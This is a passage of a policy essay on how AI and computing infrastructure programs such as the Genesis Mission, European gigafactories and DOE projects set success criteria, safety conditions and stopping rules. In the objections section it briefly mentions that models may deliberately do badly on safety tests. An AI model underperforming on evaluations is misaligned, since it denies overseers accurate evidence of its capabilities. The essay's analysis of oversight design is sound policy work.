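The AlphaFold test is the mission's closest thing to a success criterion, and it is better than the doubling goal because it has a number and an early date. But someone still has to decide which breakthroughs are comparable to AlphaFold. Biologists could agree about AlphaFold because they ran a regular contest in which programs predicted unpublished protein shapes. Few other fields have such a contest, and the official who judges the 50 breakthroughs will probably work for the department that promised them.

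A few of Gil's aims are easier to check. According to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), he wants quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. Engineers can measure a computer's error rate. The fusion date depends mostly on private companies, which will probably miss their own target dates.

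*Science A New Golden Age* (2026), a White House Office of Science and Technology Policy report on the whole American research system, sets the vaguest test. Its "simple measure of success" is that researchers ten years from now should feel free to pursue vital questions they couldn't pursue before. The goal is attractive, but I can't think of a result that would show it had failed.

### One goal or 33

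The department published 26 challenges in February 2026, and by November there were 33. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, had already objected to the first list. It pointed out that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26" and urged the department to pick a handful with measurable outcomes. It also thought that building a general platform for scientists and solving particular problems were different jobs, and that the department should decide which came first. In March the department invited proposals in 21 priority areas, which only partly matched the 26 challenges.

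The Department of Energy's reply, in effect, is that the current list is meant to be broad. The preface to that list, *Genesis Mission*, says the challenges represent "the breadth of the American scientific enterprise" and are too large for any one laboratory, company or agency. The childhood cancer challenge, for example, needs patient data from the health department and computers from the energy department. Gil compares the platform to the early internet, which looked unimportant when it joined only a few computers. The early internet would have been much less valuable if it had had only one approved use.

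A better argument for breadth is that nobody knows yet which problems AI will solve. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February Gil described a suitable problem as one where a model keeps improving as it grows larger and gets more data. On that view, teams with such problems should get more computing power, and the sensible course is to start many small projects and enlarge the ones that work. The department's awards come in two phases, which fits this approach. But the approach saves money only if someone also closes the projects that don't work. IFP expects that to be difficult because each of the 17 national laboratories has members of Congress who will defend its share.

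IFP is right that a shorter list would be easier for Congress to judge. Its historical comparison is weaker on whether a program ends, because the Manhattan Project's single goal didn't end plutonium production. Trump also told the secretary to revise the list every year to reflect progress and the administration's priorities, so new challenges can replace those that are solved.

Only a few of the 33 challenges have numbers attached.

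| Challenge | Target for speed, cost or output | Target for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy that is "faster, safer, cheaper" | Schedules at least twice as fast; operating costs more than 50 percent lower | None |
| Electric grid | Decisions 20 to 100 times faster; cost and reliability at least 10 percent better | Reliability, in part |
| Drug development | Time halved in ten years; twice as many treatments | None |

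The nuclear challenge sets numerical targets for speed and cost but not for safety, which is the problem the multitask model describes. The department could have set one for safety, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The commission still has to license any commercial reactor, so a safety limit exists outside the program, as it does at ITER. But one aim of the challenge is to use AI to speed up licensing.

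### Money and the first year

Unlike Kennedy, Trump named no sum, and he made most of the order's tasks depend on funding from Congress. According to IFP, most of the early money came from the department's ordinary budget, including $320 million to begin the platform. The administration later requested $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing, and both chambers of Congress rejected it. Wilkinson reports that Senate appropriators have proposed up to about $467.8 million for related work, and that the department is running on temporary funding that expires on December 11.

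The larger totals are sums of pledges. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers commitments from more than 15 agencies. Companies and other partners had pledged over $800 million by July and $2.5 billion by November, much of it in computing time and access to models. Google's $40 million, for instance, consists of AI tokens and cloud credits, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Companies can choose what price to put on the products they donate, so the $2.5 billion probably overstates what the partners are giving up.

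Gil told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding". He also disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Webb and Holmes had the same dispute in 1962. It is harder to settle now because Webb could ask whether a piece of science was necessary for the landing, while almost any research in physics or biology might serve a goal as broad as doubling productivity.

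The department listed its first-year results in the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026):

- 297 research projects at 369 institutions
- more than 5,000 submissions for a $293 million round of awards
- 20 participating agencies
- a new supercomputer, Lux, which came online in less than a year

The Department of Energy now writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", though the projects are much the same kind of work. They include software to run particle accelerators and a computer model of the SPARC fusion machine. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the SPARC model among twelve larger awards worth $159 million in total.

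Nearly everything on the first-year list is an input. That is reasonable, since the department made the awards between July and October and no team has had time to discover much. The risk is that later lists will also consist mostly of inputs, because projects, partners and machines are easy to count every November, just as flights were easy to count for the Shuttle. The next large machine, a cluster of 100,000 processors at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, is already planned for 2027.

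### Security terms and safety terms

Trump's order has detailed security rules that require the secretary to protect classified data, check suppliers, meet federal cybersecurity standards, enforce export controls and vet everybody who uses the platform. These rules guard against theft and some kinds of misuse, but they don't cover an accident caused by an authorized user or an AI system that does something its operators didn't intend.

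The annual report has the same gap. Trump listed six subjects for it, including the platform's capabilities, the number and training of its users, scientific results and partnerships with companies. His list leaves out accidents, security breaches and halted experiments. An energy secretary could add them, but a report that followed the order exactly would mention no problems except a need for more authority.

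The department's scientists have considered some of the hazards. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) describes plans for AI that schedules and steers experiments at nuclear facilities and for AI that drafts their safety analyses. The plans sensibly include human approval before certain steps, auditable records, and tests of the AI's output. An AI that reads every safety document may well notice things that tired people miss. But it may also produce convincing paperwork faster than anybody can review it, which would be a net loss for safety if the review was the real protection.

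That February list included a challenge called "Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise". The current list has no challenge with that title, although a broader one on nuclear weapons work may include its contents.

Under the order, the secretary sets the mission's priorities, runs the platform and keeps it secure. Trump created no independent safety authority for Genesis comparable to ITER's French regulator. That matters a good deal for the robotic laboratories and the weapons work, but little for much of the program, since software that predicts rainfall can't hurt many people directly.

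### Europe, Britain and India

Other governments have written shorter instructions that mostly set quantities. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five AI gigafactories, very large computing centers with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help build them. It also wants to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the British government promises to expand the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for researchers, twentyfold to 420 AI exaflops by 2030. An AI exaflop is a billion billion low-precision calculations a second. In 2024 India's government set out to offer startups and researchers subsidized access to at least 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work.

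Britain's 2030 target of 420 AI exaflops would take about 109,000 chips of the type used in Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer at Bristol, which reaches 21 AI exaflops with 5,448 chips. That makes the national target about the size of one European gigafactory, or of the machine planned for Argonne. If a new chip does twice as many calculations, Britain can meet its target with half as many chips, while a program whose target is a number of chips gets twice the computing power. Neither exaflops nor chip counts measure whether researchers did anything useful with the machines.

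India had signed up about 38,000 processors by late 2025, nearly four times its original target of 10,000, and its ministers responded by planning more. Nobody seems to have considered the program finished or had reason to, because the target stood for computing capacity that people wanted to keep using.

The capacity targets don't include safety limits. The EU has put some in a separate law, the AI Act, which requires developers of models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they use a gigafactory. Like ITER's license, the law comes from outside the program, and the people building the computing centers can't relax it to meet a deadline.

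### Private money and public help

All of this is small compared with private spending. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) lists planned spending this year of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is about $740 billion, up from roughly $410 billion in 2025. Not all of it goes to AI, but it is more than twice the total cost of Apollo in today's money and well over a hundred times the federal commitments to Genesis. IFP concludes that the department should consider coordinating others instead of trying to lead in computing.

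No government told these companies to build, but several governments help them. In the United States the help takes several forms:

- **Permits.** Trump's order of July 2025 on data center permitting speeds up federal approval for qualifying projects. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand for electricity.
- **Land.** The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for private data centers that month. Three of them, at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, made material for nuclear weapons.
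- **Power.** In November 2025 the department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years.
- **Taxes.** More than 30 states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption saved companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to a 2024 study by the state legislature's audit commission.

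Most of the goals attached to this help are size thresholds. Under the permitting order, a company qualifies for faster treatment by spending enough money or using enough power, without having to say what the computers are for. Virginia requires at least $150 million of investment and, in most places, 50 new jobs. The reactor loan has the most definite goal of the four, which is for the plant to deliver 835 megawatts, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to approve the restart. The data centers that use the power face building, fire and environmental rules, but nobody with similar authority to refuse approval reviews what the companies train there.

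There is a reasonable case for asking so little, since the doubts that Henrekson and his co-authors raise about officials' choices apply here too, and a company that spends its own money has a strong reason to want customers. But taxpayers share the risk when the government guarantees a loan or waives a tax, and neighbors put up with the noise and the demand for water and electricity. A threshold of 100 megawatts doesn't measure any benefit to either group.

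### Which of these can finish

Some parts of these programs are terminal. Engineers can complete a gigafactory, a supercomputer or a reactor restart, and will know when they have. The programs themselves are open-ended, even when they have a target date and a numerical goal.

| Program | Date | What people count | Safety limit within the program | Ending rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | 2035 for doubling | Projects, partners, pledged dollars | Security and vetting rules | None |
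| EU gigafactories | Early 2030s for wider capacity | Chips | None in the capacity target | None |
| UK AI Research Resource | 2030 | AI exaflops | None in the capacity target | None |
| India's subsidized computing | Five-year budget from 2024 | Processors | None in the capacity target | The budget runs out |
| US help for private data centers | None overall | Dollars and megawatts | General law | Varies; some tax breaks expire |

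Capacity targets only partly resemble the Shuttle's flight targets. A government that promises 420 exaflops can buy more chips, and a late delivery doesn't kill anyone. Pressure to finish the buildings on schedule mostly puts construction workers and the local grid at risk. The less familiar danger is that capacity targets don't cover what runs on the machines, so a program can meet all its goals while the systems trained there become more hazardous.

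Virginia's tax exemption has an end date, which is rare in this field. It expires in 2035, but under a 2023 law a company can keep it until 2040 by investing $35 billion in the state and creating 1,000 jobs, or until 2050 by investing $100 billion and creating 2,500.

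## What an explicit success criterion would change for AI infrastructure

Britain can reach 420 AI exaflops and India can keep adding processors without anyone having to show what the machines achieved. A government could adopt a stricter test based on installed capacity, a named scientific or public result, a level of AI capability, or a financial return, and people have tried versions of all four.

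| Criterion | What it leaves out | How people can game it | Who can certify it | What it ends | Where safety enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | What the machines do | Pick a flattering benchmark | Engineers, within days | Construction | Building and electrical codes |
| Named result | Every other use | Pick an easy problem or a weak starting point | Outside experts in that field | Funding for that result | Only if the method has conditions |
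| AI capability | Whether people can control the system | Train for the test; declare early or late | An expert panel, with difficulty | Whatever a contract ties to it | As a point at which to stop and check |
| Financial return | Harm to outsiders, and benefits nobody pays for | Accounting choices | Auditors | The subsidy, or investors' patience | Through liability and insurance |

### One machine, two capacities

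Even capacity, which looks like the hardest of the four to fudge, depends on the choice of benchmark. In May 2024, the two fastest computers on the standard world ranking were Frontier, in Tennessee, and Aurora, in Illinois. *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024) gives two scores for each. On the standard benchmark, which uses high-precision arithmetic, Frontier reached 1.19 exaflops and Aurora 1.01. On a benchmark that allows the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI, Aurora came first with 10.6 and Frontier second with 10.2. An official who had promised ten exaflops could therefore have reported either success or a shortfall of about 90 percent for the same machine.

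Installed capacity can also far exceed useful capacity. Workers finished installing Aurora in June 2023, but most of the research teams waiting for it did not get access until November. Six months later, engineers ran the standard benchmark on 87 percent of the machine.

### How the Department of Energy approves a large project

The US Department of Energy has a procedure for deciding, in stages, whether a large project should go ahead and whether it has succeeded. For years the rules were in its Order 413.3B. In August 2026 the department replaced that with Order 413.3C, the Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026). In general, the order covers construction and equipment projects that cost more than $50 million. Each one has to pass five approvals, called critical decisions:

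1. **Mission need.** Officials identify a gap between what the department can do and what its goals require. They may not define the need as a particular machine or building.
2. **Choice of alternative.** They compare ways to fill the gap and give a range of costs. If the top of that range later grows by more than half, they have to reconsider the choice.
3. **Performance baseline.** They fix the total cost, the completion date, the scope and the minimum performance.
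4. **Start of construction.**
5. **Completion.** They verify that the project has reached the minimum performance and approve the start of operations.

The deputy secretary decides on projects of $1 billion or more, and lower officials decide on smaller ones. A project's owner cannot be the only person to estimate its cost. The rule about mission need alone would change most AI infrastructure programs, because "more exaflops" describes equipment, and officials would have to name a problem that more computing would solve.

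The most useful idea for safety is in the Department of Energy's *Performance Baseline Guide* (2011), advice written for the older order. Each key performance parameter has an objective, which is what the department would like, and a threshold, which is the least it will accept. Managers may give up performance between the two to save time or money, but may never go below the threshold. If a computer has an objective of 200 exaflops and a threshold of 150, a manager who is running late can deliver 160 but not 140. The people who approve the project thus decide in advance which tradeoffs its managers can make.

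The guide lists safety among the requirements for a finished project, but the performance parameters it suggests are measures such as accuracy, capacity, reliability and sustainability. The department handles safety mainly through separate reviews. These are strict for nuclear facilities, where independent reviewers check that safety is part of the early design and engineers must finish at least 90 percent of the design before anyone sets the baseline. A data center needs only a hazard analysis approved by the department's local office, and that analysis covers the facility but not the AI systems trained there. Officials could add a safety requirement with a threshold to the performance parameters. Managers would then have no authority to trade it away, and the project couldn't count as complete without it. In the multitask model, the whole reward would depend on meeting the safety threshold.

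When a project can't meet its baseline, the official who approved it must explicitly decide whether to terminate it or set a new baseline, after an independent analysis of what went wrong. If the department cancels a project after setting its baseline, it must record the reasons and the money spent in writing. This is a weak stopping rule, because the person deciding has usually backed the project already and can approve a new baseline. But it prevents a date from slipping year after year without an explicit decision.

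The order has two gaps that matter for AI. It exempts grants and cooperative agreements, so it does not cover Genesis Mission awards made in those forms. And if the department chooses alternative financing to gain use of a facility, the rest of the order stops applying after the second decision. A public data center built with a private partner's money might therefore never have a baseline.

### Fifty times faster

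The department ran its Exascale Computing Project under Order 413.3B. The project's job was to get scientific software ready for exascale computers, which pass one exaflop in high-precision arithmetic. It worked on programs for modeling wind farms, reactors, earthquakes and much else. Lori Diachin, who directed it, reported the final results to the department's advisers in May 2024:

| What the project measured | Threshold | Objective | Result |
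|---|---|---|---|
| 11 applications that should run much faster | 6 run at least 50 times faster | All 11 solve a harder "stretch" problem | 9 ran more than 50 times faster |
| 14 applications new to computing on this scale | 7 solve their basic problem | All 14 solve a stretch problem | 10 solved their basic problem |
| 76 software products, scored on how well they worked with the rest | 34 points | 68 points | 55 points |
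| 267 milestones for computer makers | 214 | 267 | 267 |

Each of the 11 applications had a defined problem and a figure of merit, which measured how fast it did useful work relative to the start of the project. The nine that passed improved 70- to 3,467-fold. To certify a result, a team ran the problem and wrote it up, an outside expert reviewed it, the team replied, the expert completed the review, and a federal official signed it. Certification took four to 13 weeks per application. The Exascale Computing Project (2023) told advisers that September that it had met its thresholds, and it has since closed.

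This is a good precedent for a named result. As the project's director, Diachin has an interest in describing it as on time and under budget, but the outside reviews make the technical results believable. The teams designed their programs to run on processors from different manufacturers. But all 16 civilian applications that succeeded did so on Frontier, and by May 2024 only two teams had also met their targets on Aurora.

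The targets still had weaknesses. Six of 11 is a modest threshold. Each application had its own starting point, and an inefficient early version makes any later gain look larger, which may partly explain the 3,467. None of the parameters concerned harm, although that matters little for software that simulates wind farms. The terminal objective ended the project, but somebody still has to maintain the more than 120 software packages it left behind.

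### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to use a level of AI capability as a legal term. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's wording over seven years. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some technologies developed before artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

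No court or auditor could have applied that definition, because it doesn't specify which work counts or how much better than humans the systems have to be. In 2023 the two companies agreed on a more concrete one, according to documents The Information described the following year. It defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This financial threshold was easier for auditors to check than the original capability threshold, but it would have counted a very profitable advertising system as AGI and excluded a medical breakthrough that OpenAI gave away.

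The companies changed the arrangement again in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it, according to Microsoft (2025). A good deal depended on the verdict:

- OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.
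- Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

OpenAI therefore had reasons to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had reasons to dispute any declaration. An outside panel was a sensible way to handle that conflict, but it would have had to judge the most contested question in the field with billions of dollars depending on the result. Safety played only a small part. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including those built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The panel's task was to decide whether the systems were capable enough to change the payments, and finding them dangerous would not have changed the payments.

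In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process hadn't changed. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* confirms that in April they agreed OpenAI's payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison and the technology site The Verge both concluded that the clause was dead. The companies had other commercial reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other clouds. Even so, two companies with good lawyers and a strong interest in whether AGI had been reached chose an end date and a payment cap over a test for AGI.

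Financial return is a flawed criterion because it depends on how long the chips are assumed to last. Suppose a data center buys $6 billion of chips and earns $1.5 billion a year after running costs. If its accountants assume the chips last three years, depreciation is $2 billion a year and the center loses $500 million. If they assume six years, depreciation is $1 billion and the center makes a $500 million profit. Auditors can insist on a consistent method, but nobody knows how long the chips will stay competitive. Profit still has one advantage over capacity as a criterion, because losses eventually force a private owner to stop. A government loan guarantee weakens that constraint, since lenders lose less if the project fails.

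### Making safety evidence the condition

Reaching a capability threshold can trigger a check instead of counting as success. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make AGI development less dangerous if the US government takes it over, without taking a position on whether it should. The paper proposes making the project's goal conditional, so that its leaders could quickly give up building AGI if they had compelling evidence that they couldn't do so safely.

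Hastings-Woodhouse puts checkpoints before each model's training starts, after the main phase of training, before anyone in the project uses the model, and whenever someone wants to give it more access to data, computers or other systems. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would have to approve it by a supermajority. If the team couldn't make the case, the project would stop there.

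Requiring a supermajority changes which mistakes the board is likely to make. Suppose it has seven members who judge independently, each with a 30 percent chance of accepting a bad safety case and an 80 percent chance of accepting a good one.

| Votes needed | Chance of approving a bad case | Chance of rejecting a good case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 13% | 3% |
| 5 of 7 | 3% | 15% |

Requiring one extra vote for approval makes a dangerous approval about four times less likely, but also causes more unnecessary delays. Real members would read the same evidence and share some blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller.

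Hastings-Woodhouse would also let junior staff halt a training run, with more senior approval needed the longer the halt lasted. To leave a margin, the project would require reports well before a model reached the level that triggers a pause. The hardest problem is that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that pauses would therefore probably be necessary. Leaders who feared a rival would find such pauses hard to accept, and the proposed board might not withstand pressure from those leaders for long.

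Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed milder rules for private companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, places evaluators inside the companies, and lets the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. A fixed wait is easy to enforce and gives testers time that competition would otherwise take away. Unlike a safety case, however, the wait ends whether or not the tests were any good, so the plan's protection depends mostly on whether the government would use its power to block training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that the rules would benefit established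 companies.

Both proposals need a way to decide which models to check. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relied on the amount of computing used in training, with 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard. Regulators can know that amount before training starts, but they often learn what a model can do only afterward. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval in advance, as rocket companies do for launches. To enforce the rule, Belfield would let only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

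Belfield also warned that the scheme would make less sense if algorithms improved a great deal, and they have. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent capability gains. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A regulator who looked only at training runs above that line would have missed those models. Anthropic has a stake in how governments regulate it, but it knows the size of its own training runs better than outsiders do.

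Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A public data center is a reasonable place to apply a safety condition because researchers need its chips. The condition should depend mainly on what tests show a model can do, with the size of the training run as an early warning.

### Objections

The usual argument against any explicit criterion is that computing is general-purpose. The builders of the electric grid didn't have to justify it by naming a particular appliance, and the same data center can model both storms and proteins. A goal broad enough to cover every use would be too vague to test, while a goal for a single use would discourage the others. There is also no natural point at which to stop building computing capacity, since researchers will always want more.

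That is a good argument against a single criterion for a whole national program, but a weaker one against criteria for the projects inside it. The Department of Energy defines a program as a set of activities with a common purpose, and a project as having a defined start and end. The exascale software project, for example, ended while the laboratories went on buying computers. Even if other users take up most of a machine's capacity, the government can decide whether to pay for the next machine based on one named result.

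A government could also choose the wrong target. If it had written a criterion for AI infrastructure in 2016, it would probably have chosen one that seems outdated now. The exascale project set its targets at about that time for traditional scientific simulation, but its managers still found room for AI. Four teams spent the project's last months, until March 2024, trying machine learning on Frontier. To help identify wall materials for ITER, one team trained accurate models of tungsten alloys in a single day, which had previously taken weeks. Modest thresholds made this easier, because teams that had passed them had time to try something new. A criterion that took all of a program's effort to meet would have left no time for this.

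The danger of starting a race is more serious. In the racing model, teams give up safety because reaching a defined finish first is worth so much. A government that announced a particular AI capability as its goal would create such a finish and give other governments a reason to hurry. Using the same threshold as a checkpoint removes the prize, but it gives developers a reason to stay just below the threshold or to learn as little as possible about how close they are. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that models may deliberately do badly on tests. Outside testers and a lower reporting threshold would help with both problems, but neither would reassure a government that believes its rival has no checkpoints.

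*Three rules for technological fixes* (2008), by Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, offers a way to tell where an explicit success criterion is likely to work. The paper explains why technology solves some social problems and not others. Its rules are that the technology should largely contain the cause and effect that link the problem to its solution, that people should be able to assess its effects by relatively uncontroversial criteria, and that research helps most when it improves an existing standardized technical core. Vaccines satisfy all three because they work in almost any clinic, doctors can count the cases they prevent, and researchers build on established methods. Teaching children to read satisfies none of them very well, because results depend on the teacher, the child and the home.

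Applied to AI infrastructure, the rules separate purposes that governments often put in the same announcement. The entries are judgments.

| Purpose | Does the technology itself do the job? | Is there a clear test? | Is there a core to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time for researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better flood forecasts | Mostly, though people must act on the warnings | Yes | Yes |
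| Twice the research productivity | No | No | In some fields |
| Preventing fires and power failures in the building | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping very capable AI under control | Unknown | No | Not yet |

Capacity targets are popular partly because supplying computing time passes every test, but computing time is a means to something else. The last two rows matter most for safety. Engineers can set numerical limits for a building's hazards, as they do for other industrial sites, but they can't yet do so for the behavior of very capable models. A specification therefore has to rely on the judgment of people independent of the project.

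A purpose that fails the rules may still deserve money. Under the rules, it could be funded in stages, each with its own criterion. Early money can fund a small experiment, judged only by whether the team learned enough to write a better criterion. Larger sums can wait until a clear criterion exists. Belfield suggests something similar for a joint AI project among allied countries, which would begin with a pilot and grow depending on the pilot's results. The American fusion program's milestone payments work on a related principle. The officials who release each stage of funding need to be able to refuse, which will be harder once a minister has visited and the project has created a few hundred jobs.

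### One data center, specified twice

Suppose a government has $3 billion for a public data center. All the figures below are invented.

| Part | Capacity alone | With a result, a safety condition and a stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| End state | None | Flood forecasts five days ahead, as accurate as today's three-day forecasts |
| Date | December 2029 | First hall open by December 2029; forecasts tested over the following year |
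| Measure | 200 AI exaflops | Forecasts scored against river gauges; a first hall of at least 60 exaflops, and preferably 100 |
| Limits | Building codes | Building codes, and no large training run or new outside access for a model without an accepted safety case |
| Budget | $3 billion | $300 million for design, $900 million for the first hall, $1.8 billion for a second |
| Ending rule | None | No second hall unless the forecasts pass; the center closes in 2037 unless the legislature renews it |

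In the summer of 2029, the cooling equipment arrives four months late. A manager with only the capacity target can skip testing the backup cooling, buy chips that do well on little besides the benchmark, and open the center before anyone has hired reviewers for large training runs. Each of these choices brings the center closer to 200 exaflops, and none would appear in the announcement. Once the center meets its target, its director will ask for 400 exaflops.

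Under the fuller specification, the manager can deliver 70 exaflops instead of 100, which saves months. The manager can also open the center without the safety reviewers, but only for work that doesn't need them, including the flood model. The center can then operate at reduced capability until the reviewers are in place, much as the Navy kept uncertified submarines in shallower water. Because refusing one training run doesn't close the center, the reviewers can realistically do it. They would need to be an independent safety authority, and a team that disagreed with them would have to bring new evidence.

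The national weather service would pick the rivers after the center had submitted its model, and would score the forecasts, since the center's own staff would be tempted to choose rivers that are easy to forecast. A quarter of the machine's time would go to forecasting and the rest to other researchers, chosen by peer review.

Suppose building in stages adds $200 million, whether or not the second hall goes ahead. If the forecasts have an even chance of passing, the expected cost is $2.3 billion, compared with $3 billion for building everything at once. Staging is cheaper on average unless the chance of passing is above about 89 percent. Researchers would also wait longer for the second hall, although they would probably get newer chips.

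The stopping rule could still lead to the wrong decision. The flood forecasts might fail while another group uses the same machine to find a promising antibiotic. The director could then ask the legislature to fund the second hall for drug research, with a new test. Legislators might well agree, but they would be voting on a changed purpose, and somebody would have to explain in public what had happened to the flood forecasting project.

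The safety condition has a narrower reach than the rest of the specification. If the reviewers reject a training run, the team can try to rent chips from a commercial cloud company, which may require only payment. The public center would then have avoided contributing to the hazard without removing it. Preventing this would require a rule like Belfield's, which applies the same checks to anyone who wants a large concentration of advanced chips.
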